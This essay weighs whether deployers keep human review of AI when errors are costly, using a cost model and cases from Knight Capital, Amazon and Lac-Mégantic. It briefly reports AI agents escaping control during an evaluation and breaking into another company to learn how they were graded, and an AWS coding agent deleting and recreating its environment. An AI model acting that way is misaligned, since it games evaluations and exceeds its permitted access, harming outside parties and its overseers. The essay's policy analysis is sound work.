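# When deployers do not pay the full cost of errors: a weakness in the argument that high stakes preserve human review

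## The argument that high stakes preserve human review, and what it assumes

In human review, a person checks an automated decision or action and can stop or correct it before it takes effect. For example, a claims officer signs off on a refusal that a program drafted, or an engineer approves a code change that an AI agent wrote. The deployer is the company or public body that uses the system and decides whether anyone checks it. Review costs money and slows things down, and as automated systems improve, the reviewer finds less to correct, so the deployer has a growing reason to save the expense.

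Writers on AI policy disagree about whether deployers will give up human review. One optimistic view is that deployers will keep it wherever it matters most, because a mistake that kills a patient or empties a trading account is very expensive, and a company that faces such an expense needs no law to make it careful. This is the stakes argument. It is appealing because it relies only on companies looking after their own money, not on new institutions or unusual virtue. The argument is strong if the deployer pays for its errors. But if much of the harm is an externalized cost, meaning that it falls on other people whom the deployer never compensates, then the size of the harm is a poor guide to what the deployer will do.

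### The market prediction and its evidence

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, gave the argument an influential form in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in April 2025. They argue that AI, like electricity or the internet, is transformative but will spread slowly through the economy, and that people can control it without drastic policy or a technical breakthrough. They expect a rising share of human work to consist of controlling AI systems and specifying what those systems should do. They predict that this shift will come mainly from market forces, because poorly controlled AI will be "too error prone to make business sense," but add that regulation can and should strengthen the tendency.

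"Control" here covers more than human review. Narayanan and Kapoor are skeptical of having a person approve every action, which they call an extreme form of oversight. In most settings, they expect that either the person will approve actions without properly checking them, or the company will lose business to a less safe competitor that doesn't require human approval. They put more hope in methods between full approval and full delegation. Auditors can test a system before and during its use, monitoring can bring in a human when the system behaves in ways its designers didn't expect, and a system can learn to pass uncertain or risky decisions to a person. They predict that companies, mostly out of self-interest, will keep people in a position to intervene, though not necessarily to approve every action.

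Written out in steps, the stakes argument is short:

1. In some uses of AI, a serious error does very great harm.
2. The deployer bears the cost of that harm.
3. Human review prevents enough serious errors to be worth what it costs.
4. So, in those uses, the deployer will keep human review.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that the deployer bears the cost of errors, which its defenders seldom spell out. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute offers evidence that bears on this claim, chiefly from a comparison of four self-driving car companies. Waymo reportedly has a strong safety culture, deploys conservatively and leads the field in safety outcomes. Cruise expanded more aggressively, had worse outcomes and was about to shut down when the essay appeared. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Critics have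 often accused Tesla of using its customers as beta testers, and the company now faces lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny whose eventual cost nobody knows. Safety and market success went together, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the link is causal.

The comparison shows that carelessness can ruin a company, but it is weaker evidence for the effect of market forces alone. It covers only four companies, and one result is still outstanding. Narayanan and Kapoor say Cruise fell behind in large part because it lost its license, which regulators, not customers, took away. They describe the threat of revocation as a standing check on every company in the field. It is also unclear whether the case is about human review at all. Waymo, the safest of the four, carries passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, so any reward went to care in general.

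They also point to the slow spread of AI in settings where errors are serious. In earlier work they listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting criminal risk and child maltreatment, and found that most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. They attribute the lag largely to safety and say that regulation often enforces it. In a September 2025 post in their newsletter, by then also called AI as Normal Technology, they cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 percent of doctors reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent in 2023. On their account, overlapping guardrails, including malpractice liability, professional codes and the regulation of medical devices, keep doctors from handing their decisions over altogether. These guardrails all make doctors,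 hospitals or manufacturers answer for errors. The medical example therefore supports the claim that people stay in charge, but it does not show whether they would if patients could not sue and regulators had no licenses to withdraw.

### Concessions and later revisions

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that races to the bottom on safety have been extremely common. Their examples are fire safety in American garment factories, food and worker safety in American meatpacking, American steamboats, mining, and early aviation. They argue that these races happened because companies could externalize the costs of poor safety. Customers could not easily judge how safe a product was, and workers could not easily judge how safe a workplace was, so a careful company earned little for its care. The races ended once regulation made companies bear those costs, through standards and inspections, liability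 for outcomes, or labels that told buyers what they could not see for themselves.

Narayanan and Kapoor's modern example is social media. Feed algorithms are a kind of AI, and the companies that run them have arguably given safety too little weight under pressure from competitors such as TikTok. Narayanan and Kapoor think cars differ because their harms are easier to trace. After a crash, it is fairly easy to link the harm to the product, and the company's reputation suffers at once, whereas even researchers still dispute which harms social media caused. They expect some future uses of AI to resemble transportation and others to resemble social media. They also grant that a deployer could be so large that its eventual bankruptcy would be little consolation, though they see this mainly as a reason to prevent such concentrations of power. Their position in the Knight First Amendment Institute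 essay is that market forces will give an adequate incentive "in many cases" and that safety regulation should fill the gaps. This claim is much more modest than the bare stakes argument, and the remaining dispute is over how large the gaps are and whether anyone will fill them.

Kapoor and Narayanan have since become less optimistic on both points. They revised their view most plainly in September 2026, after AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their developers' control. In the best-known incident, hundreds of OpenAI agents reached the internet during an evaluation and broke into another company, Hugging Face, to find out how the evaluation was grading them. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) wrote in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they had been "too confident that companies would take basic control precautions." They believe that known methods, which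 OpenAI did not use, would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. They now want policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do, and they want standards for how these companies govern themselves.

The admission covers only developers who were testing their own systems. The original prediction was about the much larger group of organizations that use AI, and a hospital may well be more careful than a laboratory. Still, an outside company suffered the break-in, which matches the pattern in the older safety races.

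Narayanan has also qualified the idea that markets favor human control. Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, attribute the AI field's bias toward full automation partly to economic incentives and partly to the culture of computer science. They report that a small but growing number of businesses have turned to human-AI collaboration after disappointing attempts at automation, and they outline a market-driven way to encourage more of it. But if economic incentives also push toward removing people, the prediction needs an account of when the incentives to keep them are stronger.

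Kapoor and Narayanan have been disappointed by regulators' record so far in filling the gaps. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, they call the American government's efforts to build resilience (society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm) underwhelming. They had yet to see concrete federal action even on measures that people with opposed views of AI support, such as auditing and transparency. Another point of agreement appears in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a statement published in Asterisk in November 2025 that they wrote with the forecasters behind AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Both camps hold that current AI systems "should not be allowed" autonomous control over critical systems. Governments and companies would have to adopt that rule,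 and there would be little need for it if self-interest could be relied on to produce the same result.

### The deployer's decision

Algebra can show when self-interest would lead a deployer to pay for human review. Suppose a deployer can have a person review each decision at a cost of c. Let p be the chance that a decision contains a serious error, and d the share of serious errors that the reviewer catches. Let H be the total harm that one such error does to everyone, including the deployer, and L the error's cost to the deployer.

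Without review, the deployer's expected loss on each decision is p·L. With review, it pays c and still suffers the errors that slip past the reviewer, for a total of c + p·(1 − d)·L. Review is worth its price to the deployer when

c ≤ p·d·L

and it is worth its price to society when

c ≤ p·d·H.

The private value of review is p·d·L, and its social value is p·d·H. The two conditions differ only in L and H.

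This is a yes-or-no version of the standard economic model of accidents. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, writes x for what an injurer spends on care, p(x) for the chance of an accident, and h for the harm. Spending more lowers the chance of an accident, with diminishing returns, and the best x for society minimizes x + p(x)h. Under strict liability, the injurer pays for the harm however careful it was. Its own costs are then also x + p(x)h, so it chooses the same level of care that society would. This result depends on damages equaling the harm, which Shavell assumes from the start. The model also treats injurers as risk neutral, meaning that they weigh a small chance of a large loss at its average value. A risk-averse deployer might pay more than p·d·L to eliminate a tail risk (a small chance of a loss far larger than usual). Limited assets have the opposite effect, since a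 company cannot lose more than it has.

For a deployer of AI, L has three parts:

L = own losses + lost business + damages that victims claim and collect, up to the cap

Own losses are the deployer's money, equipment and staff time. The deployer bears these automatically, without a lawsuit. Lost business includes customers who leave and sales that stop when a regulator suspends a license, and it depends on somebody learning of the error and tracing it to the deployer. The deployer pays damages only if a victim notices the harm, connects it with the deployer, decides that a claim is worth the trouble, wins, and then collects. The cap is the most that anyone can make the deployer pay. A statute or a contract may set it, or it may be the sum of what the deployer owns and what its insurance covers. A deployer is judgment-proof if that sum is smaller than the harm. Insurance can also weaken the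 motive for care when the harm is below the cap, a problem known as moral hazard, unless the insurer charges careless customers more or requires precautions.

The right remedy depends on which part falls short. Raising a statutory cap does little if few victims claim, and making claims easier does little if the company has no assets to pay them.

### A two-dollar review

Some invented figures illustrate the decision rule. A review costs $2, one decision in a million contains a serious error, and the reviewer catches 80 percent of these errors. Each error does $10 million of total harm (H), of which $300,000 falls on the deployer and $9.7 million on other people. The deployer also loses $200,000 of business to competitors and pays $500,000 in damages, so its total loss (L) is $1 million. The lost business is not part of H because the competitors gain what the deployer loses. Damages might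 stop at $500,000 because the law caps them, because the company has no more money, or because victims recover only about 5 percent of what they lost. The decision rule gives the same result in each case.

The social value of review is 0.000001 × 0.8 × $10 million, or $8 per decision. The private value is $0.80. If review costs $2 per decision, it is worthwhile for society but not for the deployer. Over a million decisions, a deployer that drops review saves $2 million in reviewers' time and expects to lose an extra $800,000 from errors, for a net gain of $1.2 million. The expected net loss to society as a whole is $6 million.

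The error rate has not always been one in a million, and it will change again. The following results show the effect of changing only the error rate.

| Serious errors per million decisions | Value of review to society | Value of review to the deployer | Who gains from a $2 review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $40.00 | $4.00 | Both |
| 2.5 | $20.00 | $2.00 | Society; the deployer breaks even |
| 1 | $8.00 | $0.80 | Society only |
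| 0.25 | $2.00 | $0.20 | Society breaks even |
| 0.1 | $0.80 | $0.08 | Neither |

The deployer drops review once errors fall below 2.5 per million, but society would want to keep it until they fall below 0.25 per million. While the error rate is between these thresholds, the deployer runs the system without a safeguard that is worth more to society than it costs. If the error rate halved every year, that period would last a little over three years. Cheaper review would help by lowering both thresholds, but the deployer's would still be ten times society's, because c and d cancel in the ratio between them, leaving H/L.

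The stakes argument can hold even if the deployer pays for only part of the harm. At one error per million, the deployer in the example would keep review if L were $2.5 million, a quarter of the harm. This is probably why the argument so often looks right in practice. But the share the deployer must pay for the argument to hold grows as the technology improves. At half an error per million, L has to reach $5 million, and at 0.25 per million it has to reach the full $10 million.

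Higher stakes also do not strengthen the deployer's incentive to keep human review once its bill reaches a cap. Suppose that the same error did $100 million of harm while the deployer's bill stayed at $1 million. The social value of review would rise from $8 to $80, but its private value would still be $0.80.

Companies are keeping people involved while AI is unreliable, but this is weak evidence about what they will do once it is fairly reliable. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the text of a conference keynote, Narayanan argues that for now an AI agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, being automated, and working where the stakes are high. He says companies that rushed to automate their business processes are discovering limits, costs and even legal liabilities, as when an agent deletes live data. That fits the prediction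 that poorly controlled AI makes no business sense. But the decision rule also implies that companies will want review for any system with a high error rate. At five errors per million, even a deployer that bears only a tenth of the harm wants it. The prediction depends on AI being "too error prone", and developers are working to reduce the error rate.

Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably reply that nobody should review a million decisions to find one error. Suppose the system can pick out the riskiest 1 percent of decisions, and that half of the serious errors are among them. The error rate in that group is 50 per million, so review there is worth $40 to the deployer even with L at $1 million, and the deployer will keep it. Such selective review is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor already recommended, and it preserves a good part of the stakes argument. But the remaining 99 percent of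 decisions still contain about half an error per million, so review of them is worth roughly $4 to society and $0.40 to the deployer. Selection also requires a system that can identify which of its decisions are doubtful. Narayanan's keynote lists a related ability, whether an agent can look back and tell if it did a task correctly, as one of four dimensions of reliability. When his group measured reliability in models from about two years of releases, it had risen by only five or ten percentage points, while accuracy rose sharply.

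The legal rule also changes the calculation. Most accident law uses negligence, under which the injurer pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Shavell shows that negligence can also produce the right level of care, provided courts know what that level is and can observe what the injurer did. Suppose a court treats human review as part of due care. A deployer that keeps review then owes no damages even for the errors its reviewer misses, which raises the private value of review in the example from $0.80 to $0.90. Of that $0.90, $0.50 comes from being able to show that a reviewer was there, and the deployer would get that part even if the reviewer caught nothing. Courts can easily establish that a company employed reviewers, but it is much harder to establish whether the reviewers read the files or clicked through them. Shavell notes that a court cannot build into its standard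 any element of care that it cannot observe, such as how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror.

In his account, negligence also fails to limit how much of an activity takes place. In the example, each reviewed decision still carries $2 of expected harm from errors that the reviewer misses. A deployer that has met the legal standard pays for almost none of that harm, so it has reason to automate more decisions than it would if it paid for all of it.

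### When less review is better

Society does not always lose when a deployer drops a review. The social value of review is p·d·H, and d, the chance that the reviewer catches an error, can be small. With one error per million and $10 million at stake, a $2 review is worth having only if it catches at least one serious error in five. A reviewer who catches one in ten provides $1 of protection for $2, so society is better off without that reviewer, even though the stakes are high and the deployer pays only a fraction of the harm.

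Low catch rates are a realistic worry even where companies are not cynical. A person who checks 200 decisions a day for 250 days a year would meet a one-in-a-million error about once in 20 years, and it is hard to believe that anyone would stay attentive that long. Too many alarms can also weaken attention. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes a tool from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In hospitals, the tool missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. If the catch rate d falls as the system improves, both thresholds rise. At a catch rate of 20 percent, the deployer drops review below ten errors per million, and society would want it dropped below one. The thresholds still differ by a factor of ten, but some decisions to drop review that would be reckless cost-cutting at a catch rate of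 80 percent are sensible at 20 percent.

A deployer can also keep too much review. Review takes time, and the people who wait are often not the people who pay for errors. Suppose that L equals H, so that the deployer bears the full $10 million of any mistake, and that each review causes a delay that costs the applicant or patient $10. The deployer spends $2 on a review that prevents $8 of expected loss, so it keeps the reviewer. Society bears a total cost of $12 for the same $8 benefit. Liability for errors alone cannot correct this, because the deployer does not bear the cost of delay, and raising L gives it more reason to keep the reviewer. Lost business can have a similar effect, since the deployer loses more than society does when customers move to a competitor.

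Narayanan and Kapoor worry about excessive caution as well as carelessness. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) gives the example of resistance to self-driving cars, which it describes as safer than human drivers. People who block these cars do not bear the consequences of the crashes that the cars would have avoided.

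## Knight Capital and Amazon: companies that paid for their own errors

If the stakes argument works anywhere, it should work where errors cost mainly the company that makes them. That was nearly the case at Knight Capital, an American stock-trading firm, and at Amazon. When faulty changes to their software went live, Knight lost its own money and Amazon lost its own sales, within hours and without anyone having to sue. Both cases also involve much the same safeguard, in which a second person checks a software change before it takes effect. The software then handles millions of orders, too many for people to check, so a person has to catch an error before the change goes live.

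### The eighth server

In 2012 Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its main systems was an automatic router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. The official account of how the router failed is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the case brought by the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

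The trouble started with Power Peg, an old function that Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. A counter had stopped Power Peg once it had traded as many shares as the customer wanted. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. In 2012 the firm wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program due to start on August 1, and reused the software switch that had once turned Power Peg on. This was safe only if the new code replaced the old on every server. Knight installed it in stages from July 27, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

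On August 1, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which no longer had its counter, so it kept sending orders long after it had filled the customers' requests. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders became 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and it had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

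Staff at Knight had several chances to notice the error. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that named the router and the error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff watched a very large position build up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen did not show the limit, raised no alarm and could not stop an order. Engineers then tried to fix the live system by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which set off Power Peg on those servers too. The people watching saw the trades only after they had happened, so this was not human review in the full sense.

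The SEC found that "a simple double-check" of the installation could have revealed the missed server and prevented the event. Suppose, for illustration, that a check takes $200 of a technician's time and catches a missed server four times in five. Under the decision rule, with $460 million at stake, the check is worth its price to the firm unless the chance of such an error is below about one in 1.8 million per installation. Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate live price quotes. Even if Knight had believed that no error could cost more than that, a $200 check would have been worth its price at any chance above one in 30,000. Other groups at Knight already had written procedures for installing code.

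Externalized cost is an unlikely explanation for the missing check. Knight's error did affect other traders. In 37 stocks the price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight's trades made up over half the volume, and some people bought or sold on worse terms as a result. But others got better terms, and most of the $460 million Knight lost presumably went to whoever was on the other side of its trades. Leaving aside any damage to confidence in the market, the harm to society was probably smaller than Knight's own loss, so Knight had, if anything, too strong a reason to check.

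The penalty added less than 3 percent to what Knight had already lost by trading. Knight paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule, which governs brokers with direct access to the exchanges. The trading loss also left Knight with serious problems meeting its capital requirements, and in July 2013 its parent company combined with GETCO, another trading business.

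### Amazon's outages and the disputed sign-off rule

The facts about Amazon are less clear, because the company and the press disagree about what its AI tools did and what it then required of its engineers.

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported on an outage the previous December at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division. According to Futurism's summary of the report, engineers had let Amazon's AI coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and the agent decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working in. The disruption lasted 13 hours. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that at least two outages had occurred when engineers let an agent resolve a problem without intervening. The employee described the outages as small but "entirely foreseeable."

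Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool. It said the outage affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon called the claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false," although GeekWire noted that the Financial Times had reported that Amazon acknowledged a second incident.

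Amazon still added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. The Stack pointed out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an AI agent. Before then, according to TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*, Amazon's own Kiro users had not always had a colleague check the tool's code.

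The larger outages came in March and hit Amazon's shopping site. NDTV, citing internal documents reported by Business Insider, said an incident on March 2 caused 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. Customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, and Amazon's AI coding assistant, Q, contributed to the problem. Amazon lost another 6.3 million orders in an outage on March 5, after someone put a change into production without the formal documentation and approval process. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes that outage as a six-hour meltdown that shut shoppers out of checkout, account information and prices. It was one of four high-severity incidents in a week. An internal document originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a run of incidents since the third quarter of 2025, but the Financial Times, which saw both versions, reported that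 the reference was deleted before a March 10 meeting about the failures.

The episode became famous because the Financial Times also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes (The Decoder, *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*). Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it had no such requirement, and in a public reply it called reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools false. It also said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and that in that case an engineer had followed bad advice the tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It said that AI-written code caused none of the incidents.

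The documents that Business Insider reported describe a different rule. For 90 days, engineers changing any of about 335 critical retail systems would need two reviewers and would have to use an internal documentation and approval tool. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, called this "controlled friction." As described, the rule applied whether or not AI had helped to write the changes. Amazon may therefore have truthfully denied a rule aimed at users of AI while imposing one that covered everyone changing those systems. This is conjecture, but it fits both sets of statements. The evidence that Amazon increased human review in March 2026 is fairly good, but the rule about senior engineers and AI remains a contested press report.

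It is unclear whether either requirement still applies. Treadwell described the extra review as temporary, and a 90-day rule that began in March would have expired in June unless Amazon extended it. Amazon does not appear to have announced an extension or an end. Its later guidance for software engineers is general. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) presents a memo in which senior engineers decline to define good practice with AI because any definition would probably look outdated within a year. They prefer to judge engineers by long-term outcomes. This guidance leaves open what Amazon requires for its most critical systems.

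Amazon bore much of the loss from these failures, but shoppers also lost time, and merchants who sell through the site presumably lost orders. Some of Amazon's lost sales will have gone to competitors or come back the next day, so the company's loss differed from society's. Still, managers could see almost at once that millions of orders were missing, and they had a strong commercial reason to win them back.

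### How quickly review came back

By March 12, a week after the six-hour outage, Treadwell had told staff about the extra review, which no court or regulator had to order. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's market prediction and supports the stakes argument. Extra review slows the work that Amazon had been using AI to speed up, but the company reportedly accepted the delay on several hundred systems as soon as the errors became expensive.

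The response to a loss may do little to prevent different errors, though. After losing $7.5 million in 2011, Knight restricted the hours in which the faulty system could run, changed when it would stop quoting prices and added an item to a checklist. It did not check whether its other systems could also send out mistaken orders, and the SEC criticized it for guarding only against a repeat of the exact problem. Something similar may have happened at Amazon. AWS had announced mandatory peer review by about February 20, the date Quinn (2026) gives for Amazon's first reply in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*. Two weeks later, a change that bypassed an existing approval process caused the retail business's worst outage of the series. The two divisions run separate systems, and by Amazon's account the incidents were unrelated, so this is only suggestive. Still, neither the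 approval process nor the earlier loss at AWS prevented the retail outage.

Restored human review may also be temporary. Treadwell planned to invest in more durable safeguards, some based on fixed rules and some on AI agents. Replacing a tired reviewer with these safeguards is an improvement if they catch more errors, but if they don't, the company may find out only through another outage.

### Misjudged risk and externalized cost

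Knight misjudged the risk of errors that it would have to pay for itself. A deployer that makes this mistake thinks an error is less likely, or less expensive, than it is. A deployer with externalized costs, by contrast, may estimate the danger correctly and skip review because others will suffer most of the harm.

An outsider may be unable to tell these two cases apart, because neither has a reviewer. In the earlier example, a review costs $2, the error rate is one in a million and an error does $10 million of harm. A deployer that pays for only a tenth of the harm values the review at $0.80 and drops it. A deployer that would pay for all of the harm but believes the error rate is one in ten million does the same.

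The remedies differ, however. When others bear part of the cost of errors, making the deployer pay for the full harm corrects its incentive. This does nothing if the deployer already expects to pay in full but misjudges the error rate. Damages far above the harm could make up for a modest underestimate, but no amount would change the decision of a company that has not considered the error at all, because it expects no damages from that error. Knight was close to that extreme, since its reviews of its controls did not consider whether the router might malfunction.

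Regulation had not corrected the misjudgment either. From July 2011 the market access rule required brokers to have controls against mistaken orders and to review them regularly. Knight's compliance department assessed the firm's compliance with business and technology staff, and they concluded that the firm complied. However, they had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked as intended. When a rule requires a company to assess its own risks, the company will often miss the same risks it had already overlooked, unless someone from outside checks the assessment.

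Rare errors are especially easy to misjudge. Suppose each installation of new code has a one in 10,000 chance of a disastrous mistake. After 1,000 installations each, about 90 percent of firms will have had no disaster, and their managers could reasonably feel that the second technician was a waste of time. But 1,000 clean installations show only that the chance is probably below about three in 1,000. Knight's hypothetical $200 check stops being worthwhile only when the chance falls below one in 1.8 million, and a firm would need more than 5 million clean installations to establish that from experience alone.

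Companies learn best from errors that are frequent and survivable. This is a problem for the stakes argument, which is about severe errors. Amazon had four serious incidents in a week and could react to them. Knight also had several earlier incidents to learn from, but its $7.5 million loss in 2011 gave little indication of how large the later loss would be. The memo that Terkowitz presents also acknowledges that the outcomes that matter can be slow to appear and hard to measure, so Amazon has sometimes relied on figures such as the number of code changes. Those figures rise at once when engineers skip a review, but they don't capture the outages that reviewers prevent.

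Misjudging the risk of errors can lead a company to review too much as well as too little, whereas shifting the cost of errors onto others encourages only too little review. After a conspicuous failure, for example, managers may overestimate the chance of another and keep two reviewers on changes that need none.

A company also does not always decide as a single person would. The AWS employee who called the outages foreseeable had apparently judged the risk well enough. But shareholders pay for an outage, while a manager with a deadline saves the hour that a review would take. The company appeared to misjudge the risk, but the person who decided may not have borne the full cost of an error. Better estimates would not solve that problem unless the company also held its managers accountable for errors.

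Even Knight's ability to pay had a limit. Its loss was about 7 percent of the roughly $6.65 billion in positions it had taken on by accident, and that was enough to cause capital problems. If prices had moved much further against Knight, its creditors could have borne some of the loss.

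## Lac-Mégantic: a railway that could not pay for the harm it caused

In July 2013 an oil train operated by Montreal, Maine & Atlantic Railway (MMA), a small freight line between Quebec and Maine, rolled away from where its engineer had parked it for the night. It derailed in the center of Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and killed 47 people. Knight had barely been able to pay for its mistake, but MMA could not pay for the harm it caused. The railway sought bankruptcy protection the next month, and other companies and the Canadian government provided most of the compensation.

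The case involves no AI, but MMA had recently given up a safeguard that resembles human review. It had begun running trains with one person in the cab instead of two, so a second person could no longer check the first one's work.

### One person in the cab

MMA was one of only two federally regulated railways in Canada that had ever run trains with a single operator, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054*. The other, the Quebec North Shore and Labrador Railway, began doing so in 1996 and had a collision on the second day. It resumed in 1997 under 69 conditions, including at least 120 hours of training and devices that detect other trains nearby. MMA thought it could not meet those conditions and put aside the idea of single-operator trains for several years.

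A 2008 revision of the operating rules let railways use one-person crews without an exemption. In 2010 MMA began running one-person trains from the Maine border as far as Nantes, a few miles beyond Lac-Mégantic, and in July 2012 it extended the practice to Farnham, well over 100 miles to the west. The regulator, Transport Canada, had raised concerns since 2009 about MMA's handling of fatigue, its compliance with rules and its spending on maintenance. But when it met MMA in February 2012, Transport Canada explained that one-person operation did not need its approval and that MMA only had to follow the existing rules.

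At Transport Canada's request, MMA assessed the risks and identified 16. It proposed precautions, such as a radio call to a traffic controller every 30 minutes, but did not consider how one person would secure a train at the end of a shift, a job that two people had previously shared. MMA had planned about four hours of training, but several engineers, including the one who later parked the train at Nantes, got only a short briefing in a manager's office.

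### The night at Nantes

On July 5, 2013, that engineer brought 72 tank cars of crude oil to Nantes and parked them on a slope about seven miles above Lac-Mégantic. A colleague was due to take the train onward in the morning.

A train's air brakes hold only while a running locomotive keeps up the air pressure, but its hand brakes, which someone has to tighten car by car, need no air. The rules required setting enough hand brakes to hold the train by themselves, and testing them with all the air brakes released. The engineer set seven hand brakes but left the locomotives' air brakes on during the test. The train did not move, so he concluded that it was secure. But the hand brakes supplied only about 48,600 of the roughly 146,700 pounds of force needed to hold the train.

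The air brakes now depended on the lead locomotive, which was smoking heavily. Eight months earlier, MMA had repaired the locomotive's engine with a polymer that was too weak, because a standard repair would have taken more time and money. The engineer and a traffic controller agreed to leave the problem until morning. Only the taxi driver who came to take the engineer to his hotel questioned this.

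At 11:40 p.m. someone reported a fire on the locomotive. Firefighters put it out by shutting down the engine, following the railway's instructions. MMA sent a track foreman who had no background in operating locomotives, and nobody started another engine. The air slowly leaked out of the brakes, and at about 1 a.m. the train began to roll. It reached the town at 65 miles an hour. Sixty-three tank cars derailed and spilled about 6 million liters of oil, and the fires and explosions destroyed 40 buildings.

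### Whether a second person would have helped

After a lengthy examination, the Transportation Safety Board of Canada found that it "could not be concluded" whether one-person operation contributed to the poor securing of the train or to the decision to leave the smoking locomotive running.

The evidence is mixed on whether a second crew member would have helped secure the train. In the Board's tests, one person could shut down four locomotives and set seven hand brakes in a little over 9 minutes, or set 18 in a little over 17 minutes, so the engineer could have done the job properly by himself. A survey found that two-person crews were more consistent about setting the minimum number of brakes that MMA required. But the minimum for this train was nine, which would not have held it. Because the engineer tested the hand brakes incorrectly, he probably would not have noticed the shortfall even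 with a colleague. A conductor might have objected to leaving the locomotive running, but the Board could not say whether that would have changed the outcome.

Another qualified person, the traffic controller in Farnham, had a chance to catch the error. He had secured trains at Nantes himself, and after the fire he knew that no locomotive was running, but he assumed that the engineer had set enough hand brakes.

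Nobody knows what the catch rate d in the decision rule would have been, so Lac-Mégantic is poor evidence that one-person crews are dangerous. It is better evidence that MMA took too little care in general. Since 2009 the company had not given the hand-brake test to any employee in Canada, and it let employees take their qualifying exams home. It had never audited its safety system internally, although Transport Canada had pointed out in 2003 that the company lacked a procedure for doing so.

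### Who paid

MMA carried about C$25 million of liability insurance. Insurance Insider's *XL to pay $25mn in Lac-Mégantic settlement* reports a payment of that size by the insurer XL. The settlement fund for victims and creditors reached C$460 million, according to Transport Canada's *Minister Garneau is pleased with Lac-Mégantic settlement fund* (2015). The insurance was little more than 5 percent of that amount.

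The Canadian Transportation Agency, which checks that railways have adequate insurance, issued MMA's certificate in 2002 and had no duty to review it periodically. Between 2011 and 2012, MMA's Canadian traffic in dangerous goods grew by 280 percent, almost entirely because of crude oil. MMA did not report the change or buy more insurance, and the agency did not routinely ask about such changes. The possible harm rose steeply, but the most that victims could collect from MMA and its insurer stayed much the same.

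About 25 other parties paid most of the difference. Railway Age's *Transport Canada's "classified" Lac-Mégantic payment* lists C$75 million from Irving Oil, which was to receive the oil, and US$110 million from World Fuel Services, which owned it. The federal government added C$75 million, according to OHS Insider's *May 3*. These three payments make up more than 60 percent of the fund. In return, the contributors gained immunity from civil lawsuits. "None of these things were acts of altruism," MMA's bankruptcy trustee, Robert Keach, told the National Observer (2016). Canadian Pacific Railway, which had carried the oil before MMA took it over, refused to contribute. At the end of 2015 the Quebec government was suing it for C$409 million, according to Insurance Journal's *Lac Megantic Train Crash Victims' Fund to Begin Payments without CP Rail* (2015).

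The fund also had to compensate many claimants besides the families of the dead. An early plan, written when the fund was smaller, set aside C$77 million for those families and an estimated C$123 million for governments (American Bankruptcy Institute, *MM&A Railway Proposes Payments to Victim Fund*). The families' share later rose to about C$114 million (Insurance Business, *Lac-Megantic settlement enters crucial stage*). The federal government committed up to C$95 million (Transport Canada, *Support for the people of Lac-Mégantic*) for the clean-up alone, nearly four times MMA's insurance.

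In 2018 a court fined MMA's Canadian company C$1 million, the maximum under the Fisheries Act, for polluting the lake and river (Public Prosecution Service of Canada, *Finding of Guilt and Guilty Pleas in Lac-Mégantic Cases*, 2018). By then the company had been insolvent for more than four years, so a larger fine would hardly have affected it.

### Why limited assets weaken care

A company that cannot pay for an accident has less reason to prevent it. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the standard analysis. An injurer with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because it loses everything in both cases. Under strict liability, an injurer with assets y therefore chooses the level of care x that minimizes x + p(x)y, where p(x) is the probability of an accident. The socially optimal level minimizes x + p(x)h, where h is the harm an accident causes.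 When y is smaller than h, each extra unit of care saves the injurer less than it saves society, so the injurer takes too little care, or none at all if its assets are low enough.

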